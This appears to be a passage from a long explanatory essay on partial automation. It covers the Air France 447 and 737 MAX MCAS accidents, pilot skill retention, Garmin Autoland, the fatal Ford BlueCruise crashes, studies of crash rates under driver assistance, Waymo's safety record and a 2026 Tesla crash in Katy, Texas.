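The flight-control computers run a check for blocked pitot probes, and it worked, but the pilots received no message that the probes were blocked. The central warning display listed the consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle and the change to alternate law, but not their common cause. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could make a pilot think the main danger was flying too fast.

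This led fairly directly to several of the crew's later difficulties. The other co-pilot spent the first seconds reading out warning messages to find a diagnosis, so he did not notice the climb. Neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which tells a crew to switch off the automatic guidance and set the nose angle and engine power from a table. They had practised it in a simulator some months earlier, but in that exercise the speeds disagreed and no messages appeared. On Flight 447 the messages kept coming, and the BEA thought they gave the impression of many separate failures. The pilot flying later said he thought they had too much speed, and he pulled the power back to idle while the aircraft was stalling.

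The flight director, a pair of green bars on the main display that shows a pilot where to point the nose, probably misled him too. The bars vanished when the speeds became unreliable and came back by themselves whenever two readings agreed again. Before the failure they had guided the aircraft to hold its altitude, but they returned set to a vertical speed, at one point a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Only a small label on the display indicated the change, and neither pilot mentioned it. Human factors researchers call it mode confusion when a person acts as if a machine is in one mode but it is in another. The BEA thought the pilot probably followed the bars, but the recorders did not capture what his display showed.

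The missing explanation doesn't fully account for the accident. The pilot first pulled back hard on the stick before anyone could have read a message. The captain had left without clearly naming a deputy, and the two co-pilots never told each other what they were trying to do. The continuous stall warning was correct, yet neither of them referred to it. Above all, both had noticed the loss of the speed readings within about eleven seconds. A message would have confirmed what they already suspected and might have led them to the right procedure, but it is less certain that it would have made the pilot lower the nose.

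The BEA also compared reports from seventeen other crews who had lost their speed readings in similar conditions. Those crews rarely used the procedure either, and many of them thought the stall warning made no sense. But they got through it, and Airbus, Air France and the regulators had taken some comfort that none of the known events involved a significant departure from the flight path. An unexplained handover is therefore dangerous but not usually fatal. The planned safeguard was for pilots to diagnose the fault and look up the procedure, but these crews had mostly stayed safe without it.

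The stall warning had a flaw that appeared only in extreme conditions. Below a measured 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stops, because the sensors need good airflow and would otherwise cause false alarms. Flight 447 was falling so steeply that its measured speed dropped below this limit. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, and when he raised it the warning stopped. At least twice, he responded to the returning warning by pulling up. The BEA thought it was probably too late by then to save the aircraft, but the intermittent warning made it harder for the captain to work out what was happening.

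A more capable autopilot could have flown through this failure by following the procedure, which is to hold a suitable nose angle, set the power and wait. The speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most. Freezing the controls would not have been enough, because the automatic throttle had just slowed the engines to 84 percent of their reference speed, and level flight needed 95 percent. But the correct values were in the crew's manual, so the ability the autopilot lacked was fairly modest.

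The legal dispute over the crash has lasted much longer than the technical one. In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum 225,000 euros, reversing a 2023 acquittal. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* quotes the presiding judge as saying that the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted. The prosecution had focused on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier incidents, according to Republic World's *Paris Appeals Court Finds Airbus, Air France Guilty of Corporate Manslaughter*. Both companies had always denied the charge, and Airbus said it would appeal.

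### Have pilots lost their skills?

The BEA's findings suggest that the co-pilots of Flight 447 had never learned the skill they needed, rather than forgotten it. Neither had practised flying by hand at high altitude, and they had done their stall exercises at about 10,000 feet, knowing the warning was coming and with their response prepared. The pilot flying had flown 61 hours in the previous thirty days but had made only one landing. Bainbridge predicted something close to this for the generation that would follow the experienced manual operators.

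Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, 73 percent of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft along it. They flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. They did this with different amounts of automation, and then without the flight management computer, navigating by radio beacons. The researchers also introduced three instrument failures after secretly disabling the warnings for those failures.

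| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Staying on course during arrival, flying by hand | 1 of 96 assignments |
| Holding the assigned speed during arrival, flying by hand | 18 of 96 assignments (4 of 48 on autopilot) |
| Setting the final approach course without the route computer | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
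| Holding altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 pilots |
| Avoiding a stall warning when all speed readings were wrong | 15 of 16 pilots |

The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well. Only two of the sixteen said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet their handling during the arrival was not significantly worse without the automation. They did much worse on the mental tasks, and only one pilot completed the beacon navigation without any of the errors the researchers were counting. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues took as their model, pilots who stopped flying for four months likewise kept their control skills but lost much of their grasp of procedures.

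The failure of all the speed readings resembles what happened on Flight 447. Fifteen of the sixteen pilots eventually diagnosed it, and fourteen lowered the nose at the first stall warning. But half set off the warning at least four times before getting the problem under control, and one did so thirteen times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument failures did no better, perhaps because airline training repeats a few familiar ones.

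About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time on autopilot and about 7 percent of the time with neither autopilot nor flight director. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings after the speed failure (r = 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they don't.

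That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The researchers did not test the same pilots years earlier or compare them with pilots who had always flown without automation, so the weak skills they measured may not reflect a decline. Pilots who are easily distracted may also have been worse navigators from the start. The co-pilot was told not to point out problems, which made the conditions unusually hard. The results are still useful for training because they suggest that occasional hand-flying practises the skill pilots are least likely to lose.

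### MCAS and the two 737 MAX crashes

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled in a few rare conditions. *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019), a pilot's analysis of the first crash, explains that Boeing corrected this with software to avoid applying for a new type certificate or requiring more pilot training. The software, called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down if the angle of attack became too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

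The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, the software responded as though the aircraft were close to a stall. Pilots could tilt the tail back with a switch on the control wheel, but if the false reading continued, MCAS started again a few seconds later.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (Australian ATSB, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*). Mechanics had recently fitted a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, and the crew repeatedly countered it before they lost control. According to Indonesian accident investigators KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), Boeing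 had not disclosed MCAS to pilots.

Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognise an MCAS fault as a runaway stabiliser, a known failure in which the tail keeps moving without a command, and would switch off the electric motor as usual. It followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that pilots would respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the Lion Air pilots took longer, and that Boeing had not considered repeated false activations in its analysis. The investigators concluded that the assumption about pilots' responses "turned out to be incorrect". MCAS moved the tail, stopped when the pilot corrected it and then moved it again, which doesn't look much like a runaway. The false reading had also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays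 disagree, so they had several other problems to deal with.

The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had a similar problem. They switched off the electric motor, adjusted the tail by hand and flew on to Jakarta. But they described the problem incompletely in the defect log, and nobody repaired the fault before the next crew took over. As with the China Airlines 747, the problem had been managed successfully at first, so the people who took over had little warning.

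Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By then Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how to respond to this failure. When a false sensor reading set off MCAS shortly after take-off, the pilots did switch off the motor. But the engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the hand wheel that moves the tail. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

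Three crews faced a false activation, and one of them landed. Three cases are too few to estimate how often crews would recover, but these outcomes are hard to reconcile with the assumption that an average crew would solve the problem in seconds. The second crash is also evidence that missing information was not the only cause, because the Ethiopian pilots knew far more than the Lion Air pilots and still could not recover.

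Albright worried that the argument over Boeing's design would distract airlines from improving pilot training. He has a point, since one crew did save the aircraft, and the Indonesian investigators also criticised training and maintenance. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors and thought that removing any one of them would have made the accident less likely or less severe. But the pilots' difficulties began with the software. Without MCAS, the same faulty sensor would still have given them a false stall warning and confusing displays, but nothing would have pushed the nose down.

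### More capable or merely narrower?

When the Indonesian report came out, Boeing told reporters that its software changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air flight from ever occurring again (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019). In the version that the FAA approved in 2020, MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the tail too far for the pilots to hold the aircraft level by pulling on the control column. Boeing also revised the manuals and the training.

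The limits on repetition and force narrow what the software can do. They don't help it detect a false reading, but they reduce the damage it can do when it acts on one. The sensor comparison makes the software slightly more capable, because it can now detect that some of its information must be wrong. It still can't tell which sensor is right, so it stops. Flight 447 shows the limit of comparing sensors. The A330 compared three readings, but this was little help in choosing a good one once several probes had iced up.

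This is mostly the first of Norman's two remedies, making the machine do less. Boeing could let MCAS drop out because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it for the rest of a flight, and losing it doesn't suddenly give them a difficult new task. The remedy is less attractive for an autopilot in cruise. On Flight 447 the autopilot stopped when its information became unreliable, and the danger came from what it left the pilots to do.

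### Accident rates before and after automation

Accident rates continued to fall after Norman described their decline in 1989. Jets with computerised cockpits have had fewer fatal accidents per flight than the generation before them, and jets with protections like the A330's have had fewer still. Better engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and collision warnings probably account for part of the improvement.

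The BEA's comparison with seventeen other crews shows roughly how the autopilot can lower the overall crash rate despite an accident like Flight 447. Including that accident, one of eighteen known cases ended in a crash. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew meets this failure once in 100,000 flights. It would then cause one crash in 1.8 million flights, and the autopilot would reduce crashes overall if it prevented more than one in the same number of flights by reducing fatigue and error. Some crews would also crash after a speed failure while flying by hand, which would lower that threshold. Air France alone was making about 350,000 flights a year, so even a small benefit on each ordinary flight would add up.

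The original MCAS fares much worse by the same reasoning. An autopilot does useful work on nearly every flight, whereas MCAS existed for conditions that most crews would never meet. Two aircraft of a new type crashed within five months after the sensor MCAS relied on failed, and because the system had few ordinary errors to prevent, it offered little benefit to offset that harm.

### An aircraft that lands itself

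Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, is closer to fully capable. It takes over when the pilot can no longer fly, chooses an airport, flies there and lands without help. Without it, if the only pilot on a flight with passengers can no longer fly, the plane usually crashes. Even a second pilot is an imperfect safeguard, as the United Airlines simulator study showed.

On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers on board used Autoland to land itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, and Garmin described the landing as the system's first use in an emergency, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025).

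The pilots were not helpless, though early accounts could give that impression. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the cabin rapidly lost pressure on the way from Aspen, and the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged. The operator praised their judgement in a statement reported by Thurber (2025) in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, and the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day.

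Unlike the A330's autopilot, Autoland kept control during the emergency, so the pilots did not have to take over just after the cabin lost pressure. They could still monitor the system, but it did not depend on them. However, one successful landing is very little evidence of how often Autoland would fail, and a loss of cabin pressure does not test how it would handle false speed or angle readings. The pilots could probably have landed the aircraft themselves, so we also can't estimate from this flight how many lives the system will save when nobody on board can fly.

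## Hands-free driving compared with manual and driverless cars

An airline crew that loses its autopilot in cruise usually has minutes to recover. A motorway driver whose automation fails may have five seconds, and has not practised taking over in a simulator. But cars are easier to study than airliners in one respect, because manual, partly automated and driverless cars all now use public roads and crash often enough to provide useful statistics.

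SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards, divides driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed. At Level 2 it does both, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when it sends a request. A Level 4 car doesn't need a driver to take over within its stated conditions, and a Level 5 car wouldn't need one anywhere. The levels describe what the driver and the car are each responsible for, so a Level 4 car doesn't necessarily drive well.

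The SAE standard classes partial driving automation as Level 2 and describes these systems as able to detect and respond to only some objects and events, so they are partially capable by definition. Many require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off on motorways Ford has approved, provided they keep looking at the road.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia

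On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. Just over a week later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E in the same mode hit a Hyundai that had stopped on Interstate 95 behind a broken-down Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota both died. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) reconstructs the two crashes, largely from data that the Fords recorded.

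| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone |
| Longest clear view of the stopped car | about 12 seconds | about 5 seconds, if no other car was in the way |
| Alerts to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 seconds | mostly on the central screen | forwards, but probably at a phone |
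| Monitoring software's rating of the driver | attentive, medium to high confidence | attentive, high confidence |
| Braking or evasive steering | none | none |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, with three glances at the road in between. The NTSB gives the total for those glances as no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and about a second in another, but either would be too little. The last glance took 0.2 seconds. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

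Ford had fitted a camera on the steering column to prevent this. Its software treated a driver as distracted only after five unbroken seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away from the road about 96 percent of the time without setting off an alert. At 75 mph, the car would travel more than 500 feet between glances.

The monitoring software had a different weakness in the Philadelphia crash. A camera image from two seconds before impact shows the driver facing forwards, holding a dark object that resembles a phone near the top of the steering wheel. The software could estimate the direction of her gaze, but it could not tell whether she was looking at the road or at a phone in front of it. This is a version of Bainbridge's broken alarm, with a second partially capable machine monitoring the person who was supposed to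 monitor the first.

Alcohol may have contributed to both crashes, so neither is clear evidence against partial automation. The NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and she had also used cannabis at some point. Drunk drivers crash manually driven cars too, and 12,429 people died in 2023 in US crashes that involved at least one drunk driver. The Honda's driver in San Antonio had about four times the alcohol level at which Texas presumes intoxication, which may be why he had stopped in a traffic lane.

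The drivers just ahead of the two Fords also had trouble. In San Antonio, a woman in a Chevrolet without cruise control changed lanes and narrowly missed the Honda. In Philadelphia, the driver of a Hyundai Genesis swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. Her car may also have hidden the stopped cars from the Ford until shortly before the impact. An alert driver would therefore have had a fair chance of avoiding the crash in San Antonio but a much poorer one in Philadelphia, at least at 72 mph. At the 45 mph limit, the driver would have had a clear view for nearly eight seconds.

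The NTSB gave the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which it attributed to over-reliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it gave the probable cause as the driver's impairment and distraction, and again attributed the distraction to over-reliance. It listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to properly link the car's speed management to BlueCruise as contributing factors.

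### A stopped car at motorway speed

Neither Ford braked, partly because of how the company designed its adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. Above 65 mph, the system does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking hard by mistake on a busy motorway is also dangerous. The owner's manual gave general warnings about the cruise control's limits but did not mention this one.

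Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, helped little more at that speed. It brakes only when the camera and radar together indicate a hazard with high confidence. The Philadelphia car registered the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero on a scale where braking required five. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stationary car when approaching it at high speed in the dark.

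Ford's hands-free system is a clear example of partial capability. Ford knew the system could not reliably recognise stopped cars and left them to the driver. Stopped cars are rare enough on a quiet motorway that a driver can use the system for months without discovering this limitation.

Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to WardsAuto. That seems fair about the equipment, and it is compatible with the NTSB's criticism that the design relied too much on a person likely to stop watching. Ford's spokesperson also called alcohol a key factor in "these incidents", which is misleading about San Antonio. The NTSB ruled out intoxication of the Ford driver there, and the drunk driver was in the stopped car. In another statement, reported by Shepardson, Ford described the Mach-E driver as impaired in only one of the crashes. The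 NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said Ford's updated version of BlueCruise would not have prevented either crash.

More capable automatic braking might have saved lives in San Antonio. A US safety standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires automatic emergency braking to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least to activate at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if a car at 74 mph began braking at the distance a car at 62 mph needs to stop, it would hit the Honda at about 39 mph. In research on rear-end collisions, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury is about 76 percent at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph. The standard doesn't specify how much a car must slow down when it brakes from above 62 mph, so the NTSB's calculation is only illustrative.

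### Looking at the road and being ready to act

Long glances away from the road are dangerous in hand-driven cars as well. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens in which people drove by hand and an occasional hazard appeared just after they looked up from a display in the car. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and sometimes crashed. In the last five seconds before his crash, the San Antonio driver never looked at his screen for longer than 1.6 seconds at a time, so none of those glances was long enough to fall in the second group, but he hardly looked up between them.

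People are also more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. In laboratory tests where half of the road scenes contained a hazard, people could detect hazards with 80 percent accuracy after viewing a scene for a quarter to half a second. When only one scene in a hundred contained a hazard, people given a brief view missed 57 percent of them. Hazards are also rare for a driver supervising a reliable system on an empty road.

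Other experiments measure how long people take to resume control after the car asks them to. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 75 mph covers 300 feet. The averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, and people took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take over when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

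These times probably make partial automation look better than it is, because they are measured from the moment the car signals that the driver must take over. Neither Ford gave such a signal. Their alerts told the drivers to look at the road but didn't warn them that anything was on it.

The NTSB recommended that Ford's software add up short glances over a longer period. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), a test-track study by researchers at Volvo, suggests that stricter camera monitoring like this would help less than one would hope. Drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour, then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking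 at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. A camera that measured gaze perfectly would not have identified these drivers. The share on a real road could be lower, because people on a test track may assume that nobody would let them come to harm.

### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

Two crashes can show how partial automation fails but not how often. In *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, looked for an effect of partial automation on crash rates. She took police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 and selected motorway crashes in which a car ran into the one in front or drifted out of its lane, the two kinds that partial automation could plausibly prevent.

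She then compared cars of the same make with different equipment. Some 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues had no crash-avoidance system, some had emergency braking, some had emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, and some had partial automation, which adds steering. For 2013–2017 BMWs, she could compare only lane departures, because the cars with adaptive cruise control also had a better emergency brake. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for the state, the model year, and the driver's age and sex.

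In the table below, a rate ratio of 0.75 means 25 percent fewer crashes per mile than the comparison group.

| Cars and crashes | Comparison | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end, motorways | emergency braking against none | 0.51 (0.36–0.71) |
| Nissan, rear-end, motorways | partial automation against emergency braking alone | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
| Nissan, rear-end, roads up to 35 mph | the same | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
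| Nissan, lane departure, motorways | partial automation against lane-departure prevention alone | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) |
| Nissan, lane departure, roads up to 35 mph | the same | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure, motorways | the same | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) |

The Nissan system appears to prevent about a quarter of the remaining motorway crashes, but at least part of that reduction must come from something else about the cars or their owners. Cars with the system did even better on slow local roads, where its steering barely works and drivers seldom switch it on. The gap in lane departures was also wider after dark, which suggests that these cars had better headlights, but Cicchino had no record of each car's headlights. People who paid for the optional system may also have been more careful drivers or done a different mix of driving.

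A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Cicchino cites a trial in which Volvo drivers used a similar system for 8 to 20 percent of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If Nissan owners used theirs as little, and the risk was the same on every motorway mile, even a system that prevented every rear-end crash while it was on could cut the total by no more than 20 percent. The observed difference was 26 percent. However, Nissan owners may have used their system more than the Volvo drivers did.

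Cicchino's study found lower crash rates for the Nissans, for reasons nobody has established, so the NTSB oversimplifies when it cites the study as reporting that partial automation did not lower crash rates. The study also did not find that partial automation raised crash rates. The BMW interval includes both a reduction of about a third and an increase of 17 percent. These were early systems that required hands on the wheel, so the result may not apply to BlueCruise.

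Other research that Cicchino reviews is similarly inconclusive. A comparison of General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, its hands-free system, found no meaningful difference in crash risk. Several studies found that drivers looked away from the road more often and for longer when partial automation was on. However, a study of Cadillac drivers on ordinary roads found less hard braking with Super Cruise than with manual driving in similar conditions. That could mean the system avoids risky situations, but hard braking is only an indirect measure of crash risk.

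### The emergency brake

Emergency braking, the least automated system in Cicchino's table, shows the clearest benefit. It roughly halved rear-end crashes on motorways, and other US studies across several manufacturers found reductions of 49 to 50 percent on all roads.

Insurance claims show a similar ranking. Cicchino summarises a 2021 analysis of the same Nissans and BMWs by the Highway Loss Data Institute, the IIHS's sister organisation. Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and adding adaptive cruise control or partial automation brought no further reduction. BMWs had 13 percent fewer claims with emergency braking and 25 percent fewer when they also had adaptive cruise control, though better emergency braking on those cars may explain the difference. Adding the steering system made no further difference. These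 reductions are much smaller than 50 percent because claims include all kinds of collisions, most of which emergency braking could not prevent.

An automatic emergency brake is also only partially capable. It failed to act in both Ford crashes, and it sometimes brakes when there is no hazard. But it takes over for only a second or two and leaves the rest of the driving to the driver, so she has little opportunity to become inattentive. When it misses a hazard, she is usually no worse off than she would have been without it. An intermediate machine is plainly better than none here, which counts against a simple reading of Norman's claim. The problem seems to start when a partially capable machine also takes over the ordinary work that was keeping the person attentive, which is closer to the explanation behind the lumberjack effect.

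Partial automation also has limited room to prevent more crashes than automatic emergency braking does. Only 6 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstate motorways. Other safety systems can already prevent some of these, and drivers leave partial automation off much of the time.

### Why Google gave up on driver assistance

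Google tested a system similar to BlueCruise in 2012, more than a decade before the Ford crashes. It lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways. The employees had promised to pay attention the whole time and knew that a camera in the car was filming them. Google later described one who turned round at 65 mph to look for a laptop on the back seat so that he could charge his phone. In 2017 John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, told reporters that others had napped or put on make-up. He said drivers who had lost track of the road found it hard to take over again. Google dropped the motorway assistant and concentrated on cars that would never need a passenger to drive.

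Google has not published figures from the trial, and Waymo has a commercial interest in this account because it now sells driverless rides. The behavior is still significant because the participants had promised to pay attention and knew they were on camera. Google chose Norman's second remedy, making the machine more capable, and needed years of further work before the cars could carry the public without a driver.

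### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars operate at Level 4, within particular cities. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The cars drove the 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, with nobody in the driving seat.

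The researchers calculated the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimates of traffic in the same areas. They left out motorways and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes. Compared with this benchmark, Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists. They also had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, but there were so few of these crashes that the 95 percent interval is wide, from 39 to 99 percent.

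Waymo's own staff did most of this work, so the choice of benchmark deserves scrutiny. The benchmark includes an estimate of unreported crashes, which makes the human record look worse. It also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Including them is reasonable for judging whether Waymo makes a city safer, but less so for judging whether its software drives better than a sober person in a new car. A 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo was again a partner, partly addressed these problems by using insurance claims and adding a second benchmark of recent cars with driver aids. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than the newer cars.

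Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that such figures cannot show whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. Human drivers would therefore cause less than one death, on average, in the 56.7 million miles of the 2025 study, and a driverless fleet could have several times the human death rate without the difference showing in the data. Waymo has since driven well over 100 million miles, which makes the comparison more informative but is still too few miles to be conclusive.

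Waymo's cars don't handle every exception either. In December 2025 the company recalled its software after cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Later that month a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city. The cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm it. There were so many requests at once that some cars sat waiting in the road. Waymo's staff advise the cars rather than drive them, and nobody has to take control within three seconds, but a fully capable system would not have needed the staff's confirmation.

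The cars tend to fail differently when they recognise a problem. A Waymo car can stop and wait, which blocks traffic and annoys people but seldom kills anyone at city speeds. BlueCruise had no equivalent response to a stopped car ahead because it did not detect a reason to wait. The school bus cases show that a driverless car can also fail to detect a reason to wait.

### Why the three records don't line up

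No study has compared manual, partly automated and driverless cars on equal terms. Separate studies have found driverless cars far safer than manual ones, and partly automated cars about as safe as manual ones or less safe. These studies differ greatly, so their results can't simply be combined into a ranking.

| | Driving by hand | Partial automation | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | every kind | mostly motorways | city streets, in the 2025 study |
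| Miles | estimates from traffic counts and odometers | often unknown for the time the system is on | company logs |
| Crashes | police reports, which miss many minor ones | reports that depend on the maker hearing of the crash | company reports based on the car's own sensors |
| Cars | all ages and conditions | fairly new | new, with professional maintenance |

Road type alone can reverse a comparison of crash rates. In 2021, interstates carried 26 percent of the miles Americans drove but had only 10 percent of the crashes, so any system that people use mainly on motorways will look safe compared with the average for all roads. Cicchino notes that when the researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the amount of motorway driving, the gap between cars with and without its Autopilot system shrank.

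Crash reporting is just as uneven. Carmakers must tell the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), about serious crashes that involve Level 2 systems, but they can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when an employee found the driver's post on an internet forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB a month after it happened. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford submitted 35 such reports, three of them about fatal crashes. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports, because the number of unreported crashes is unknown.

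A fair test would compare manual, hands-free and driverless cars of the same age, with the same emergency brake, on the same roads and in the same weather, using the cars' own recorders to count crashes. Until somebody does this, two narrower conclusions are reasonable. Driverless cars in Waymo's cities have probably had far fewer injury crashes than people driving there by hand. Researchers have not shown that partial automation provides a benefit beyond the emergency brake, or that it increases crashes overall. The case against partial automation rests on how badly its drivers handle exceptions, and the evidence for that is considerably better than the evidence about total crashes.

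### The crash in Katy, Texas

Even a well-reported crash can be misclassified. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight across a T-junction in Katy, near Houston, and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden the driver-assistance system, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, which notes that local authorities at first reported the system as engaged at the time of the crash. The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. These early accounts made it look as if a partly automated car had failed while its supervisor was unconscious.

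Within days, Tesla executive Ashok Elluswamy gave a different account, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He wrote that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, reached 73 mph, and kept his foot on the pedal even after the impact. Tesla had an obvious interest in this version, and outsiders could not yet check it. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, Covering Katy reported.

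Two weeks later, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) supported the main point. Data from the car indicated that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system, then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

Some of the coverage then erred in the other direction. The Next Web reported that the NTSB had found that the driver, not the software, caused the crash. But the NTSB's findings were preliminary, and it had not yet determined a probable cause. The data show what happened to the accelerator but not why. A driver who deliberately floored it, one who mistook it for the brake, and one who slumped onto it unconscious might all leave much the same data, but the implications for the car's design would differ.

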